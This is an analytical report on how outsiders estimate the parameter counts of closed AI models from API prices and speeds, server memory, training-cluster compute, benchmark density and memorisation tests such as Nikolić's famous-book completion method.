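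Researchers can use open-weight models to test how much price and speed reveal about a model's size, because many companies serve the same weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same parameter counts as DeepSeek-V3. In April 2026, nine providers served it at speeds from 21.6 to 206.9 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The highest price was 3.1 times the lowest.

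Suppose the slowest of these services had offered a secret model with 37 billion active parameters, and an outsider had estimated its size by comparing its speed with that of the fastest service. The outsider would have estimated 355 billion active parameters if they assumed that speed is inversely proportional to size, and 3.4 trillion if they used the square-root rule.

The spread didn't shrink over the year. In October the fastest of ten providers was nine times as fast as the slowest, and prices differed by up to a factor of 36, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2 (Non-reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*.

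Speeds vary even more for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis found a 30-fold range among 16 providers, although their prices differed only about ninefold. Cerebras, which makes its own unusual chips, was the fastest at 1,647 tokens per second. Providers may also run the model differently. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the providers' accuracy ranges from 78% to 104% of a reference service's.

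Much of the variation comes from hardware and software. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports that one H100 serving each user 50 tokens per second produces 8,973 tokens per second in total, at a cost of $0.036 per million. *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X*, also from SemiAnalysis, reports 38,497 tokens per second and $0.011 per million for AMD's newer MI355X at the same speed per user. An outsider who mistook one chip for the other would misjudge the cost by a factor of about three. Better software also increases speed. The developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, reported 230 tokens per second for one deployment of DeepSeek-V3.2, more than four times what most providers achieved.

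Companies also sell the same model at different speeds. Nebius served DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64.5 tokens per second and offered a "Fast" version at 137.9. Speed can also change with demand. Claude 4 Sonnet slowed by 40% after its launch, to just above 45 tokens per second, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger batches while Anthropic was short of chips. An outsider who measured the speed before and after the slowdown and assumed equal hardware would have thought the model had grown by two thirds.

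The most important further problem with prices is that nobody outside the company knows its profit margin. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. Chips process input tokens in parallel, so the cost is mostly for arithmetic, which depends on the number of active parameters. On H100s at $2 an hour, running 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, Anthropic would break even at that price if the model had about 2.25 trillion active parameters. If 85% of the price is profit, the same calculation gives about 340 billion. The price can still rule out extremely large models, provided the company isn't selling at a loss.

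Some companies may accept losses or very low profits, and a subsidised price would make a model look smaller than it is. Zhou and colleagues think DeepSeek had little interest in making money from its service and mainly wanted to keep its chips free for research.

A price can also change when the model's size doesn't. OpenAI cut the price of its flagship reasoning model by 80% in 2025 without replacing the model. DeepSeek raised its prices when it updated V4-Pro in August 2026, although the model stayed the same size.

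A price cut that comes with a new model is harder to interpret. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 but $25 for Opus 4.5, which also generates text faster. Some observers infer that the newer model is much smaller. Others think it may be similar in size but run on Amazon's newer Trainium servers, which became widely available at about that time. The price and speed alone fit either explanation.

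### Estimating Claude Opus from its speed on one platform

Comparing the speeds of two models on the same cloud platform avoids the errors that profit margins, subsidies and price cuts can introduce into estimates based on price. If the platform runs both models on the same kind of chip, the comparison doesn't require knowing which chip it is.

Programmers discussing the size of Claude Opus online have used this method. One of them compared Opus 4.5 with gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon runs models from many developers. Gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4 bits each, so the chips read roughly 2.55 gigabytes per token. Its listed speed on Bedrock was 1,748 tokens per second, which gives

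1,748 × 2.55 gigabytes ≈ 4,460 gigabytes per second.

Opus 4.5 ran at 57.4 tokens per second. If it had the same bandwidth available, its active parameters would take up

4,460 ÷ 57.4 ≈ 78 gigabytes.

That is 78 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, or about 155 billion at 4 bits. A similar calculation for Google's cloud platform gave about 100 billion.

Estimating the total parameter count from the active count requires assuming a ratio between them. Among the open models in the original comparison, the ratio of total to active parameters ranges from 10 in a small Qwen model to 31 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Opus 4.5 would then have 0.8 to 2.4 trillion parameters in total at 8 bits, or 1.6 to 4.8 trillion at 4 bits. Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Opus is just above the highest of these estimates. The speed measurement doesn't help determine the ratio, and Anthropic could have used one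 outside the open models' range.

The estimate of active parameters is also less secure than it looks, because the result changes a lot with the model used for comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads about 37 gigabytes per token at 8 bits, and Artificial Analysis measured it on Amazon's service twice in 2026. Its page for gpt-oss-120b also suggests that 1,748 tokens per second isn't typical of Amazon. Amazon needed 11.2 minutes for a task that Groq, another chip company with its own service, finished in 3.7, and Groq ran at 473 tokens per second. Amazon's usual speed was therefore probably well below 473. Keeping the speed of Opus 4.5 fixed, these figures give:

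| Comparison model on Amazon's service | Tokens per second | Active parameters of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original figure | 1,748 | 78 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis | below 473 | below 21 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, April | 50.0 | 32 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, October | 92.6 | 60 GB |

The measurements come from different months and tests, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the method. Even so, the two results from DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by almost a factor of two, though its size didn't change. The highest speed for gpt-oss-120b may come from a faster tier, different chips or a measurement error.

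Two models on the same platform may not get equal bandwidth. Amazon offers both Nvidia chips and its own Trainium chips, and can give a larger model more of them. If Opus 4.5 runs on more chips than the comparison model, the calculation underestimates its size. The square-root rule, applied to the original comparison, gives 4.7 trillion active parameters. That number isn't credible, since the rule comes from dense models and the two speeds differ by a factor of 30, but it shows how much the estimate depends on assuming equal bandwidth.

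Two models on one platform can also differ in batch size, speed tier and use of speculative decoding. An outsider can look for speculative decoding by requesting very predictable text, such as a long list of consecutive numbers. The small draft model guesses more of those tokens correctly, so a service that uses the technique should speed up. Comparing the closed model with several open ones of roughly the size it might have also helps, as does measuring them all at the same times of day over several weeks. If the open models' speeds on that platform don't match their known sizes, the method can't be trusted for the closed one.

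## Estimates from server memory and training clusters

The memory of the servers that run a model limits its total parameter count. The cluster that trained the model limits the training compute, and therefore the active parameters. Chipmakers publish memory sizes, and large data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders know much more about the hardware than about the models. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumptions needed to infer a parameter count from the hardware.

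### What fits in memory

A model's parameters and the stored data about users' texts share the fast memory attached to the AI chips. Frontier models are too big for one chip, so providers spread each model over a group of chips connected by fast links. In an eight-chip Nvidia B200 server, these links carry more than ten times as much data per second as the network between servers.

According to NVIDIA, its B200 server has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, and a rack from its GB200 series, which links 72 chips, has up to 13.4 terabytes. Amazon's Trainium 2 chips have 6 terabytes per 64 chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*. Google can join 144 racks, each with 64 of its Ironwood TPUs, into a pod. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) puts the memory of the whole pod at 1,770 terabytes.

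| System | Chips | Fast memory | Parameters at one byte | Parameters at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 server | 8 | 1.44 TB | 1.44 trillion | 2.88 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 UltraServer | 64 | 6 TB | 6 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Google Ironwood cube | 64 | 12.3 TB | 12.3 trillion | 24.6 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | 13.4 trillion | 26.8 trillion |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 1,770 trillion | 3,540 trillion |

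NVIDIA also advertises 30.2 terabytes of "total fast memory" for the GB200 rack, but this includes slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs. Using that figure would more than double the ceiling. For Trainium 2, the last column assumes that Amazon stores parameters at 4 bits and the chip converts them before using them, because AWS lists no number format below 8 bits for the chip.

The figures in the table leave no room for users' texts, and a provider needs that room to serve many people at once. Suppose the memory is full and the chips read all of it for every token. If parameters take up half the memory, the chips read twice as much data per user as that user's text alone would require. They read five times as much if parameters take up 80%, and ten times as much at 90%. Some forum commenters therefore treat half the memory as the limit for efficient service. That limit gives 0.7 to 1.4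 trillion parameters for a B200 server, 3 to 6 trillion for a Trainium 2 UltraServer and 6.7 to 13.4 trillion for a GB200 rack, depending on the precision.

A provider can exceed these limits by spreading a model over several servers and accepting the slower links between them. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3, which takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while an eight-chip H800 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory. An outsider who assumed that the model had to run efficiently on one such server would have estimated at most 320 billion parameters, less than half its real size.

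### Why a TPU pod sets almost no limit

A group of Ironwood chips can have almost any size. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists configurations from four chips up to the full pod. Switches connect all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack to each other, but each Ironwood chip has direct links to only six neighbours. Data crosses at most six links between any two chips in a cube, and up to 32 in a full pod laid out as 16 by 24 by 24 chips. Communication gets slower as the group grows, but the fast links don't suddenly end at a particular size.

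A model that filled half of a pod's memory at one byte per parameter would have 885 trillion parameters. If it used a thirtieth of them for each token, training it on 100 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 14 times as much as Nesov assumes for the largest training runs of 2026, so training compute would limit the size of Google's models long before memory did.

The limit varies among Google's older chips. According to Google Cloud, a TPU v5p pod has 8,960 chips with about 95 gigabytes each, or roughly 850 terabytes, which is also too much to be a useful limit. A pod of the later TPU v6e has only 256 chips with 32 gigabytes each, or about 8 terabytes, which is less than one GB200 rack. The newer TPU 8i, which Google designed mainly for running models, has 288 gigabytes per chip. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes a pod layout that works out at 1,152 chips,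 or about 332 terabytes. It also says the new network more than halves the greatest distance between chips, which should make very large models more practical to serve.

The memory in Google's servers is of some use for estimating the size of other companies' models. Anthropic rents Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Trainium 2 accounted for about half of the power of Anthropic's chip fleet at the end of 2025. If Anthropic offers the same Claude model through both Amazon and Google, the model has to run on both companies' hardware, so the systems with less memory set the practical limit on its size.

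### From a ceiling to an estimate

The ceiling can serve as an estimate only if developers make their models about as large as their servers can run efficiently. This assumption is somewhat plausible. Larger models tend to be better, but costs jump once a model no longer fits comfortably, so developers have reason to stop just short of that point. One forum commenter guessed that doubling a model's size beyond it would triple its cost.

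The same commenter estimated that Claude Opus 4 might have 3 trillion parameters, which would fill half the memory of a Trainium 2 UltraServer at one byte per parameter. At half a byte, the same reasoning gives 6 trillion. Musk's later figure of 5 trillion for Opus is within this range, but most other plausible guesses would be too. Nesov's estimate of about 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026 also relies on server memory. At half a byte each, 10 trillion parameters would take up 37% of a GB200 rack's memory.

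Two commenters agreed about the memory of each server, but their estimates of GPT-5's parameter count differ by a factor of two to seven, largely because they disagreed about which servers it had to run on. The first thought OpenAI had to be able to run GPT-5 on every server it had, including older eight-chip ones, because chips were scarce and it couldn't be sure of the demand in advance. His lower estimate was about 300 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill half the memory of an H100 server. His upper estimate was 900 billion, because Chinese developers had built good models of about that size despite having to spread them over several servers. The second commenter replied that OpenAI was already receiving many B200s and could keep its older chips busy with other work. He estimated that the GPT-5 series had about 2 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each would fit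 on a B200 server and leave about 440 gigabytes for users' texts.

Open-weight models give some idea of how often developers fill their servers. Amazon makes the Trainium chips, but its Ergo model has only 1.1 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits take up a fifth of the memory in a Trainium 2 UltraServer. The half-memory rule would have given an estimate of 3 trillion parameters. The largest open model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which is nearly all the memory in a B200 server but only a tenth of that in a GB200 rack.

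These open models aren't ideal tests for closed ones, because their developers may want customers to be able to run them on smaller machines. They still show that a developer with access to a big server won't necessarily train a model that fills its memory. The developer may lack the compute to train a larger model or prefer to serve more users with a smaller one.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists 20.7 terabytes of memory for the Trainium 3 version, about three and a half times the Trainium 2 version's. Applying the half-memory rule to the newer server would give an estimate of 10 trillion parameters instead of 3 trillion for the same model.

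### From a training cluster to a parameter count

Estimates from training clusters start with the number of chips. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the company achieves 35% of that:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing by six and by the number of training tokens gives the active parameters. The last column applies the ratios of total to active parameters in the large open models, which range from 18 to 33:

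| Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 27 to 50 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 450 billion | 8 to 15 trillion |
| 174 trillion | 260 billion | 5 to 9 trillion |

The first row uses the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and the last uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter. The same cluster could therefore have trained a model with anywhere from 5 to 50 trillion total parameters, even if the outsider knew the compute exactly. Using some of the 90 days for reinforcement learning would leave less compute for the initial training and reduce the likely size further.

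Server memory can narrow the range a little. If the company wants to run its model on one GB200 rack and keep half the memory free for users, the model can't have more than 13.4 trillion parameters. That rules out the totals in the first row but not 1.5 trillion active parameters, because a model that used an eighth of its parameters for each token would have only 12 trillion in total.

### What chips, power and buildings reveal

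Outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity fairly well. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix of chips Nvidia had sold and the power each needs, such as 1,275 watts for an H100 including its share of the server's power. The result was about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

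The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for its power capacity comes from a memo by OpenAI, a competitor. By that figure, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and estimates that Amazon's site in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium 2 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic is probably the site's main or only user.

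A company's capacity doesn't determine how much compute it uses for any one model, because it needs most of its chips for other things. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A 90-day run on 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP under the assumptions above, and one on 40% would take 1.9 × 10^27. This eightfold range is much wider than the uncertainty about the fleet.

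A developer is unlikely to use a very large share of its chips for one training run. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP could have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in early 2025, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". Training runs also don't necessarily grow as a developer adds chips. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5, released that year, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

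### Epoch AI's estimates for Grok

xAI has been more open about its hardware than its main competitors. Musk said that the initial training of Grok 3 had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2. From the timing, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred that xAI had used its Colossus cluster, with about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP.

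Epoch AI labels the estimate "high-precision", but other public figures suggest a wider range. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Musk's factor of ten gives only 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk also said that Colossus might be closer to 15 times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer. If training compute grew by the same factor, Grok 3 would have used 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's figure.

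R&D World also reported that Grok 3 took about 200 million GPU-hours. To reach 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, each chip would have needed to average about 640 trillion operations per second. The same calculation gives about 340 trillion for both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, 200 million GPU-hours would yield only 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI might have reached the higher speed with 8-bit arithmetic, or the reported hours might be too low.

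Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, based on information about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training. At roughly $2 an hour, that would cost about $490 million. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips had run at the same speed as those that trained Llama, the same hours would give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of both the hours and the FLOP rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are "often vague".

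An error of less than a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about model size. With 5 × 10^26 FLOP, xAI could have trained a model with 2.8 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, or one with 830 billion on 100 trillion tokens. Musk's figure for the later Grok 4.20 is only 0.5 trillion total parameters. This suggests that a company with enough chips for a very large model may choose to sell a much smaller one. However, xAI may have trained Grok 4.20 separately, so Grok 4 was not necessarily as small.

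### No comparable estimates for 2026

No comparable public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say which clusters trained a particular model or for how long, and outsiders can't work this out from the companies' total capacity or spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 5 billion hours, 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its compute went into any one model.

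By 25 November 2026, Epoch AI had published new work on spending, chip shipments and the leading companies' computing capacity, but its page listed no training compute estimate for a closed model released that year. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is for the year's largest training runs in general, so using it for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would require assuming that the model was among them.

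## Estimates from benchmark scores and memorised text

Outsiders can learn little about a particular closed model from hardware, but they can send it questions and grade its answers. Unlike speed and price, the answers depend very little on the provider's chips or profit margin. To estimate size from the answers, outsiders need a test whose scores depend mainly on parameter count. Tests of reasoning and coding don't work well, because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from small models. Tests of memory work better, though they have given minimum sizes more reliably than exact ones.

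### Small new models and large old ones

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares open-weight models that run on a MacBook. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, takes up 57 gigabytes at about 4 bits per parameter and scores 23 on a combined benchmark index. The newer Gemma 4 26B has a quarter as many parameters, takes up 14 gigabytes and scores 31. Judging size by these scores would put the two models in the wrong order.

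In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure how fast small models are catching up. They trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on benchmark answers from its parameters and training tokens. They then used stronger models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. This let them estimate a model's "effective size", the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match its score. Dividing effective size by actual size gives the model's capability density. Gemma 2 9B had a density of about 3, so it performed like a reference model with about 27 billion parameters. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1.

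Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

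At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year. An outsider who compares a new closed model with year-old open ones could therefore overestimate its size by a factor of 11. Correcting for the release date wouldn't solve the problem, because the law describes only the densest model at each date. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of its time, but Xiao and colleagues found it wasn't the densest.

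There are several reasons to doubt the 3.5-month figure. An effective size of 27 billion parameters is over 30 times the size of the largest reference model, so estimating it requires a long extrapolation. Extra training also raises a small model's density. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so some of the apparent gain per parameter came from using more training compute per parameter. The researchers had an interest in the result too, since they develop the MiniCPM models, one of which had among the highest densities.

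Contamination is another problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train on data resembling the tests, which inflates scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that related training text accounts for part of the reported gains in reasoning, but doesn't consider those gains illusory. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing their statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Small models have clearly improved a lot, but the rate of improvement is too uncertain to infer a parameter count from a reasoning score.

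### How much a parameter can store

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem it has never seen, but it can reliably say where an obscure botanist was born only if it stored that fact during training. Better training methods may therefore do less to help a small model match a larger one in factual recall than in reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no significant improvement in factual recall per parameter between 2023 and 2026. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirmed the result but noted that it doesn't refute the Densing Law for other abilities.

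Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Picking the right capital from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled datasets of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and found that the models could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with the parameters reduced to 8-bit precision. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. They also found that capacity depends on the model's training time, its architecture and how much of its training data is useful.

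Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data instead, so that the models had no patterns to learn. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. They measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to write down the dataset using the model's predictions.

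The amount of memorised data rose with dataset size until it reached a plateau. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised it by only 9%.

The two results measure somewhat different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could retrieve and use, while Morris and colleagues counted any gain in predicting random strings. Both can be turned into a minimum size:

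parameters ≥ bits recalled ÷ bits per parameter.

If tests showed that a model stored a trillion bits, it would need at least 280 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 500 billion at 2 bits. These are lower bounds because some of the model's capacity may be unused, and much of it goes to grammar, code and other things that a test of facts doesn't measure. The bounds aren't strict, though. Morris and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not find the best way to store the data, so the true capacity could be higher than 3.6 bits per parameter. At 5 bits, the minimum would fall to 200 billion parameters.

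Nobody could apply this formula directly to a frontier model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 could hold 2.4 trillion bits, and if each correct answer demonstrated 10 bits of knowledge, an outsider would need 240 billion correct answers to account for that capacity. The practical alternative is to ask a small sample of questions and compare the model's score with the scores of models of known size.

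For example, in a regression on the calibration models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, explains 84% of the variation in total parameters (R² = 0.84). The error for a single model can still be large, because the errors have a standard deviation 40% as large as that of the sizes. If the sizes had a standard deviation of a factor of five on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the errors would be within a factor of about three in either direction. Nobody can check the relation above 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model, so estimates for larger closed models would be extrapolations.

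### Completing famous books

A test can also measure how well a model remembers text word for word. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. He sampled 100 passages from each text at each of six lengths, and used five differently worded prompts per passage. A model got a point for a passage if any of its five answers was right. Four obscure recent texts provided a baseline for how well each model predicts writing it probably hasn't memorised. The test takes 123,000 short queries per model.

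The result for each model is a list of 444 numbers, consisting of its accuracy on every text at every length, with and without the baseline subtracted. Nikolić reduced each list to a single score, *z*, using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. He then fitted the scores of 19 dense open-weight models to their known sizes:

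parameters ≈ 41.18 billion × e^(0.62z).

A model with a score of 0 should have about 41 billion parameters, and each additional point multiplies the estimate by 1.86. The fit has an R² of 0.95. To test it, he left out one model at a time, repeated the whole calculation with the other 18 and predicted the missing model's size. All 19 predictions were within a factor of two.

This test is easier than it looks. The calibration models range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but only two have more than 124 billion, and both are versions of Llama 3.1 405B that the company Nous Research trained further. When Nikolić left one out, the formula was still fitted to the other. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the formula would work for an unrelated model of that size, and none for dense models with a trillion parameters.

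Nikolić also compared models in pairs. For each text, he averaged the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths, then checked whether one model's advantage across the 37 texts was too consistent to be due to chance. Treating each text as one unit matters because a model whose training data included *Moby-Dick* unusually often will do well on it at every length. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the dense models, when the test indicated that one model was larger, it was correct about 91% of the time, and it detected about 87% of the pairs in which one was larger.

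### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models

The formula comes from dense models, so for mixture-of-experts models Nikolić gave a lower bound on total parameters rather than an estimate. The bound is either half the size given by the formula or the size of the largest dense model that the mixture-of-experts model beats in the paired test, whichever is larger.

The resulting bound was below the true size for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested, which have 80 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Those 16 successes are encouraging but can't rule out a failure rate of, say, 15%. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the formula gave 302 billion, and the bound held only because he had halved that result. The overestimate contradicts part of his reasoning, which was that a mixture-of-experts model can't remember more than a dense model with the same total, so the formula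 should never overestimate the total.

The bounds were often far below the true size:

| Model | True total | Size from formula | Lower bound | Bound ÷ true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 billion | 667 billion | 405 billion | 40% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 billion | 198 billion | 111 billion | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 billion | 434 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 118 billion | 111 billion | 28% |
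| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 302 billion | 151 billion | 86% |

The median bound was 31% of the true size, but the multiplier needed to recover the true size ranged from 1.2 to 9 across these 16 models, so tripling the bound for a closed model could be far off. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro have the same listed total parameter count, but the formula gives one a size more than three times the other's.

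### Results for closed models

Nikolić tested 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. He treated them all as possible mixture-of-experts models. The main results were:

| Model | Size from formula | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 billion | 49 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 638 billion | 405 billion |
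| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 144 billion | 104 billion |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 435 billion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 139 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 billion | 12 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 billion | 9 billion |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 96 billion | 104 billion |

Among Anthropic's models, the bounds put Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, as the prices and product names suggest. The gap between Opus and Sonnet is small partly because no dense model larger than 405 billion parameters was available for comparison, so the paired test can't give a higher bound.

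Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion parameters for each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. He suggests from this that OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, but his results for open models show that this doesn't follow. A model gets that bound by beating Cohere's Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, and four of the open mixture-of-experts models have the same bound although their true totals range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. GPT-5.4 could therefore be several times as large as GPT-4o. The bound for GPT-4o is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters, but also with the 670 billion that its price and speed allowed.

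The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is close to 20 billion parameters, a figure that Microsoft researchers had copied from an article and then withdrawn. It supports that figure a little if the model was dense, but the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

Applying the multipliers of the 16 open models to the bound for Claude Opus 4.6 would give a total between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters. Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Opus is nearly 12 times the bound, a larger multiplier than that of any of the 16. This is weak evidence against his figure, since none of the 16 has more than a trillion parameters and nobody knows how the multiplier changes at larger sizes.

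### Do all developers train on the same books?

The method assumes that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of a text the more often it appears in their training data. If one company includes 50 copies of *Hamlet* and another removes all but one, the first company's model will probably reproduce more of the play even if both models are the same size.

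Nikolić can't inspect the training data, so he checked whether models do well on the same texts. He ranked the 37 texts by accuracy for each of his 56 models and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts. He considers this strong support for the assumption, but the check would miss the most damaging violation. If a developer trained on ten times as many copies of every famous text, its model would do better on all of them and their ranking could stay the same. The rankings might also agree because some texts are easier to predict, whatever the number of copies. The comparison with obscure texts doesn't rule this out, because a ranking of only four texts is very noisy.

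### Does size outweigh everything else?

Nikolić also assumes that size affects the score more than training time, architecture and later fine-tuning do. The good fit for dense models supports this, at least for models trained in fairly similar ways. But Carlini and colleagues found that the relation between size and memorisation became more complicated when they compared different model families, and outsiders have to compare across families to estimate a closed model's size.

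Storage capacity can't explain why model size should be the main influence on these scores. The 37 texts probably total about 4 million words. At 10 bits per word, a generous estimate, memorising them all would take 40 million bits, which would fit in about 11 million parameters at 3.6 bits each. Even the smallest calibration model has 700 times as many. Each model could have learned every text perfectly, so the score measures how much of its capacity it used for famous texts while also learning from trillions of other tokens. Larger models generally use more, but a developer could change that by choosing different training data. Nikolić's bounds are weaker than the bound from storage capacity because they depend on closed models following the same pattern as the open ones he tested.

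The same problem affects comparisons between generations. The formula's size estimate rises more than fourfold from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Google may have made the model larger, but it could also have changed the architecture, as Nikolić notes, or trained the model on more copies of old books.

### Refusals and concealment

When asked to continue a literary text with one word, some models refuse or add a comment. The test counts these replies as wrong, so the model looks smaller than it is. A lower bound on its size remains valid but becomes less useful. Heavy fine-tuning for a specialised task such as coding can have the same effect if the model forgets much of the literature it memorised, so Nikolić tested only general-purpose models.

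A provider that wanted to hide a model's size could train it to forget famous texts or filter them from its answers. Another provider might do the same only for copyright reasons. Outsiders could look for a filter by checking whether accuracy is suspiciously low on famous texts but normal on obscure ones, although a small model would show a similar pattern.

Overestimates are worse than underestimates, because they would make the lower bound false. A company that wanted a small model to look large could train it repeatedly on the 37 texts, which Nikolić lists in his paper. A service that looked up the passages online would also get an inflated score. Reasoning before answering could raise accuracy too, so he included only models that let users turn reasoning off. This excluded Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series, and the method can't be used on any future model that always reasons first.

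## The obscure-facts test and the dispute over its results

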